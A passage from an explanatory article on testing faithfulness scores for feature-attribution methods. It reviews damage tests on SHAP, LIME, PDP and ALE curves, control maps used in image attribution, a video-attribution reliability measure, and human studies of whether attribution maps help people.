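Selbæk and Hammer warn against a seemingly simpler way to predict from SHAP values, which is to add up the attributions for each training row and interpolate between nearby rows. Completeness already fixes each sum, so a score based on these predictions would depend only on the model's outputs and not on how an explanation divides them among the features. For the six-pixel image, (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10) both add up to 10, so they would lead to the same prediction.

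They tested the four methods on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, with four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The table shows the average $R^2$ on the real datasets. For the second column, they shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but matched them to the wrong feature values. For the last column, they fitted one multiplier per curve to the model's predictions.

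| Method | Original curves | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The score is highly sensitive to damage. Rescaling helps LIME most because its regularised fits make the curves too flat. Much of LIME's low score therefore comes from values of the wrong size rather than missing information.

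The ranking of SHAP and PDP reversed on the five synthetic datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive approximation to the model. SHAP scored 0.005 lower than PDP on these datasets, as the theorem predicts. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP scored 0.096 higher than PDP.

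The theorem also implies that multipliers can't help when features are independent. In the synthetic data, they made almost no difference for three of the four model types. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, they raised PDP's $R^2$ by 59% for the neural network but by only 3.9% for the random forest. Selbæk and Hammer estimate a loss of 1 to 2% from leaving out the multipliers at correlations typical of real data. Their results on real data don't support this, since multipliers raise PDP's $R^2$ from 0.702 to 0.805, or 15%.

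### Which scores respond to the damage

Selbæk and Hammer then compared their score with five established ones on the real datasets. They added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own, and also tried the shuffled curves. The table shows how often the original explanation ranked above the damaged one under each score, where guessing would give 0.5.

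| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions ($R^2$) | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation, a close relative of sensitivity-n, did slightly better than the new score, but the difference was too small to show which is better. Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their score is better.

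Complexity and sparseness usually gave a better score to the damaged version. Both scores improve when the attribution is more concentrated, and random noise often concentrates it by inflating some features more than others. Concentration may make an explanation easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct. In the six-pixel example, putting all 10 units on F would give the best possible complexity score, although the model doesn't use F.

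Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mainly tests the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Part of the problem may be how they applied it. They changed the inputs by small random amounts, and this form of infidelity requires slopes, whereas SHAP values and curve readings are contributions. The paper doesn't mention converting the contributions to slopes.

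A simple model shows what would happen if contributions were used as slopes without conversion. Let $f(x) = x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The slope is always 1, but the contribution relative to the mean is $x$, so infidelity would be proportional to the average of $(x-1)^2$, which is 2. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the contributions raises this to $2+\sigma^2$, but shuffling them leaves it at 2. This would explain why infidelity detected noise but not shuffling, though not why the shuffled version scored better. Infidelity computed by removing features doesn't have this weakness. For the six-pixel image, removing one pixel at a time gives 0 for the exact contributions and 8.67 for the same values in reverse order.

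The results for max-sensitivity show that a score can pass a damage test without measuring faithfulness. Max-sensitivity measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and smaller changes count as better. Noise makes the curves jagged, so the score gets worse. But damage that replaced every attribution with the same fixed list of numbers would give a perfect score.

The study's other limits come from its use of additive curves. A sum of one-feature curves can't represent interactions, so an explanation gets no credit for describing them. Selbæk and Hammer also note that damaging the curves may favour scores that work closely with curves. Their approach suits tabular data, where a column such as age means the same thing in every row. The same pixel may show a dog in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve for its brightness would explain little. Researchers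 can still use the damage test on images by corrupting the attribution maps directly.

### Maps that should score badly

A score can be tested by applying it to control maps, which ignore the model, alongside maps from real attribution methods, and checking that the controls rank last. This test doesn't need a good explanation to start from. Stassin and colleagues used three control maps in their comparison of 14 scores: random values, the output of a Sobel edge detector, and a bright central spot that was the same for every picture.

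No faithfulness score ranked all three controls near the bottom for every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and selectivity both ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. For pixel flipping, this may be partly because flipping pixels in random order makes scattered holes. The monotonicity score ranked the central spot best or worst, depending on the dataset.

Which controls should fail depends on what the score measures. The central spot never changes, so it should get a perfect robustness score, and it does under max-sensitivity. A random map changes when the network's weights are randomised, so it does well on tests that expect the attribution to change. For squared error, the uniform and all-zero maps are more useful controls.

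When a control beats a real method, the score may be faulty, the method may be bad, or the control may contain useful information. Photographs often have their subject in the middle, so removing the central pixels first can lower the model's output quickly, even though that order was chosen without using the model. Testing the score on a model with known contributions can help separate these explanations.

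Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, combined a random control with a consistency test. They found that some perturbation scores rated random maps above real attribution methods, and they suspected that deletion was creating misleading inputs for the network. Their reliability measure is

$$\frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q},$$

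where $\rho_{pq}$ is the Spearman correlation between the rankings of methods on videos $p$ and $q$, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on video $p$. Videos on which the random map does well therefore count for less.

However, the measure can't detect a score that fails the control equally often on every video. If only a quarter of the methods beat the random map on each video, every weight is 0.25, so the weights cancel and the result is the same as if every method had beaten it. The share of methods that beat the control should therefore be reported separately.

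IoU can pass both the consistency and control tests while measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a network relies on the background in every picture, as the six-pixel model does, and people always mark the object. IoU would rank "object" first every time, so its ranking would be perfectly consistent. A random map would average an IoU of 0.365 on the six-pixel image, below the 0.5 for the exact contributions and the 1.0 for "object", so the control would come last and IoU would pass that test too. Only the damage test would reveal the problem, and only if the damage moves credit from the background to the object.

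### Do better scores mean more help for people?

Even a score that measures faithfulness well may not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. Selbæk and Hammer describe rebuilding predictions as an automated version of simulatability, which tests whether people can predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. They acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features could do well on their score and be useless to a person. In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran simulatability tests with people on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in only a few cases, such as LIME on tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

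In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared automatic scores with human performance. Participants worked with an image classifier's predictions on ImageNet and on a harder task, telling dog breeds apart. Overall, attribution maps helped participants no more than similar training images did. On the dog breeds, people who saw attribution maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

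How much an attribution map helps people also depends on the task. In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues asked people to use these maps to identify a classifier's bias, learn its strategy on images that were hard for non-experts, and understand its failures. Each method's benefit varied widely across the tasks, so a single score per method could not have predicted all the results.
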